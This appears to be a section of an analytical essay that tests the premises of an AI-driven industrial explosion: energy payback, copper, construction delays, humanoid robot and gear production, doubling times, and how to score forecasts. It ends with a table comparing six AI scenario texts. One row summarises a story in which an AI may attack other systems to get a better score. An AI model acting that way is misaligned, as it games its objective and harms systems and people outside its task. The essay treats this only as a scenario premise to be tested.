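A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. That would limit the growth of an economy that ran entirely on such panels, which would need at least eight months to double even if it used all its energy to make more of them. To double in three months, it would need panels that generate the energy used to make them in about four months. Lighter panels with short lives might do that, but nobody makes them on a large scale.

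Fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first, but Binder estimates that quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, he expects a doubling time closer to two years than one.

Minerals are less of an obstacle to fast growth than they first appear. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and most of it is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take roughly another 800 million. Mines now produce 23 million tonnes a year. Doubling the stock in one year would take 35 times that rate, and doubling it in three months about 140 times. But there is enough copper in the ground, aluminium can replace it in most wiring, and mining is only about 1% of the economy's output, so even a large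 rise in the cost of mining would slow growth only slightly.

Time is the harder part, because a new copper mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to production, much of it spent on exploration and permits. Binder's doubling times assume an average delay of six months for structures. Tesla's factory in Shanghai was built in 168 days, but Binder says most factories take one to two years. Robot crews working through the night could shorten these times, and a government that wanted the mines badly enough could waive the permits, but each of these is a further premise.

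One of the scenario's own comparisons skips a step. According to the scenario's estimates, Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But this leaves out the weight of the rest of the supply chain, including the factories that make its steel, glass and chips. The conclusion holds in this case, because Binder's tables include the suppliers and still give about a year.

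A commenter on Binder's post saw a possible gap there too. The commenter thought factories for advanced chips might become the main bottleneck after a few doublings, since they are complex and slow to build. Binder doubted it because chips make up a small part of the capital such an economy needs. But he said he hadn't investigated in detail, and the question remains open.

### Getting started

All these doubling times describe an economy that already consists mostly of robots, mines and heavy industry. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) estimates how long today's economy would take to become one. Binder starts from current American industry, assumes that robots can already do all the work, and keeps living standards from falling. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four to five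 years to double under his most plausible assumptions, and roughly half as long to double again.

He also varies his premises separately. If all output beyond present consumption is reinvested and there is no construction delay, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. Capping reinvestment at 30% of output raises that to 3.8 years, while a one-year construction delay alone raises it to 5.6. With both changes, it takes 6.7 years. The construction delay slows growth more than the reinvestment cap does, which gives a sceptical reader reason to check that premise first.

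Robot production is another premise to check. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and project about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If the scenario's robots are mostly humanoids, production has to rise 60-fold during 2028, to 12 million a year.

American production of fighter planes in the Second World War grew 2.8-fold a year, and at that pace a 60-fold increase takes four years. In the scenario, factories convert about five times as fast as in that war, so the story's numbers are consistent with each other. But its output of a million robots a month depends on that fivefold speed, which the scenario describes as a reasonable but very uncertain guess about what a million superintelligences could achieve.

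Parts would also be a problem. A humanoid needs precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's present output of the scarcest kinds would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and twelve million would need 24 times that output. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand suddenly surged, but only by 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of that year.

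Their estimate assumes that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't build robots, so it doesn't directly test a story in which superintelligence is in charge. Binder also holds technology fixed. Both estimates show how much the scenario's AIs would have to improve on present methods, and the required improvement is much larger for the first year than for the doubling time. A doubling time of about a year looks defensible for a mature robot economy, but there is much less support for going from almost no useful robots to a million a month within a year. A reader who questioned only the doubling time would miss this weaker premise.

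### The same start with a slower ending

The scenario invites readers to write their own version that branches off where they think the story first goes wrong. Here is a short one.

Superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Congress approves the zones in 2028, but the first large American factories take two years to open. The robots turn out to need dexterous hands, which triple the number of gears per robot, and the gear makers fall behind. Voters who have lost their jobs want houses and cheaper electricity, so the government lets only 30% of output go into new capacity. New plants take a year to start producing. The AIs give excellent advice throughout, and American electricity generation doubles for the first time in September 2034.

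All of this could happen with AIs as capable as those in the original. The date comes from Binder's case with 30% reinvestment and a one-year delay, counted from January 2028. The two-year construction time for factories and the extra gears come from Denain and Rivière, who found that building a factory outside China usually takes two years or more and that hands like those on Tesla's robot could triple the demand for gear reducers. The slow story could be even slower. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a participant in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra expects going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years. He points out that Waymo's self-driving cars work but will still need years to replace most taxis.

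The two stories agree about AI but differ about how long factories take and who gets the output, so those are the premises to investigate next. Binder thinks political resistance would eventually fail because some state or country would always allow the robots and grow rich. That may be true, but it is a judgment about politics, and his input-output tables are not evidence for it.

Some evidence suggests this kind of exercise helps. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston studied people with strong views on the death penalty. Asking them to be fair and unbiased made little difference to how they judged research on the subject, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction reduced their bias. A reader who writes a second story should still check that the probabilities add up to 1, since Tetlock's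 experts assigned too much probability to each scenario they had thought through.

### Forecasts that can fail

"A million robots a month" sounds like a forecast that anyone could score, but the scenario doesn't define a robot. Manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, which is nearly three million a month. A usable forecast also has to define its terms and name who will do the counting. These would test different premises of the robot economy:

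- Manufacturers will make at least one million humanoid robots in a single month before January 2029, according to Epoch AI.
- World production of planetary reducers, one of the scarce kinds of gear, will pass 30 million in 2028, ten times the present figure.
- A car-sized factory outside China will go from groundbreaking to production in under six months before 2029.
- American electricity generation in 2031 will be at least double that of 2027, according to official statistics.

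Each forecast needs a probability. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. If a forecast applies only when superintelligence exists by 2028, the forecaster should say so beforehand, and it shouldn't be scored if that condition fails. Denain and Rivière published a set of robotics questions with the forecasting site Metaculus, so readers can already make numerical forecasts for some of these trends.

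The forecaster also has to record any change in the criteria behind a forecast. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered the task length he thought an AI must handle before it could automate coding. He lowered it from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This is a reasonable way to learn from evidence, but it means his forecast changed partly because he had lowered the requirement. Readers can separate that effect from faster progress only if the change is written down.

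For now, the claim that a fully automated economy could double in about a year holds up as a claim about what would follow from full automation. Doubling in three months would take new energy technology and much faster construction. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right. Electricity figures for the years after AI can do most jobs will be better evidence than any of the models.

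### The six texts compared

The outcome in each of the six texts depends on a quantity or rate that the author had to assume, and some of these assumptions can be checked sooner than others. Chemists could measure assembly errors for the chips in "Tinker" without waiting for better AI, but nobody can observe how long the last step of *AI 2027* takes until a superhuman AI researcher exists. Only Kokotajlo's two scenarios have dates, so only they can support a claim about timing or be shown wrong about it when those dates pass.

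| Text | Essential premise | Best available test | Result so far | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tinker" | Proteins can assemble fast chips with very few faults | Measure errors when proteins or DNA position nanotube transistors | The parts exist, but no such chip beats silicon | Consequence: progress accelerates if hardware cycles are short and the work doesn't get harder too quickly |
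| "That Alien Message" | A machine can use data far more efficiently than people do | Put AI systems in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics | Some find hidden laws, but unreliably | Possibility: human speed and use of data are not a ceiling |
| "Understand" | Each improvement to a mind helps enough with the next | Measure how fast AI models improve as they take over more AI research | About twice as fast at one company, with the cause in dispute | Consequence: intelligence runs away if the gains don't shrink |
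| "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" | Separate effects in machine learning combine in one system within days | Check each cited effect, then test them together | Several effects are real, but nobody has tested the combination | Possibility: an AI may attack other systems to get a better score |
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | Language models become products that people pay for | Compare its dated statements with events | Mostly right on technology and weak on politics | Likelihood and timing, for AI products up to 2026 |
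| *AI 2027* | Automated AI research leads to superintelligence within about a year | Track how much AI speeds up research, then what follows | Research is speeding up, but the later steps remain untested | Timing, still open, for automated AI research; consequence for the rest |
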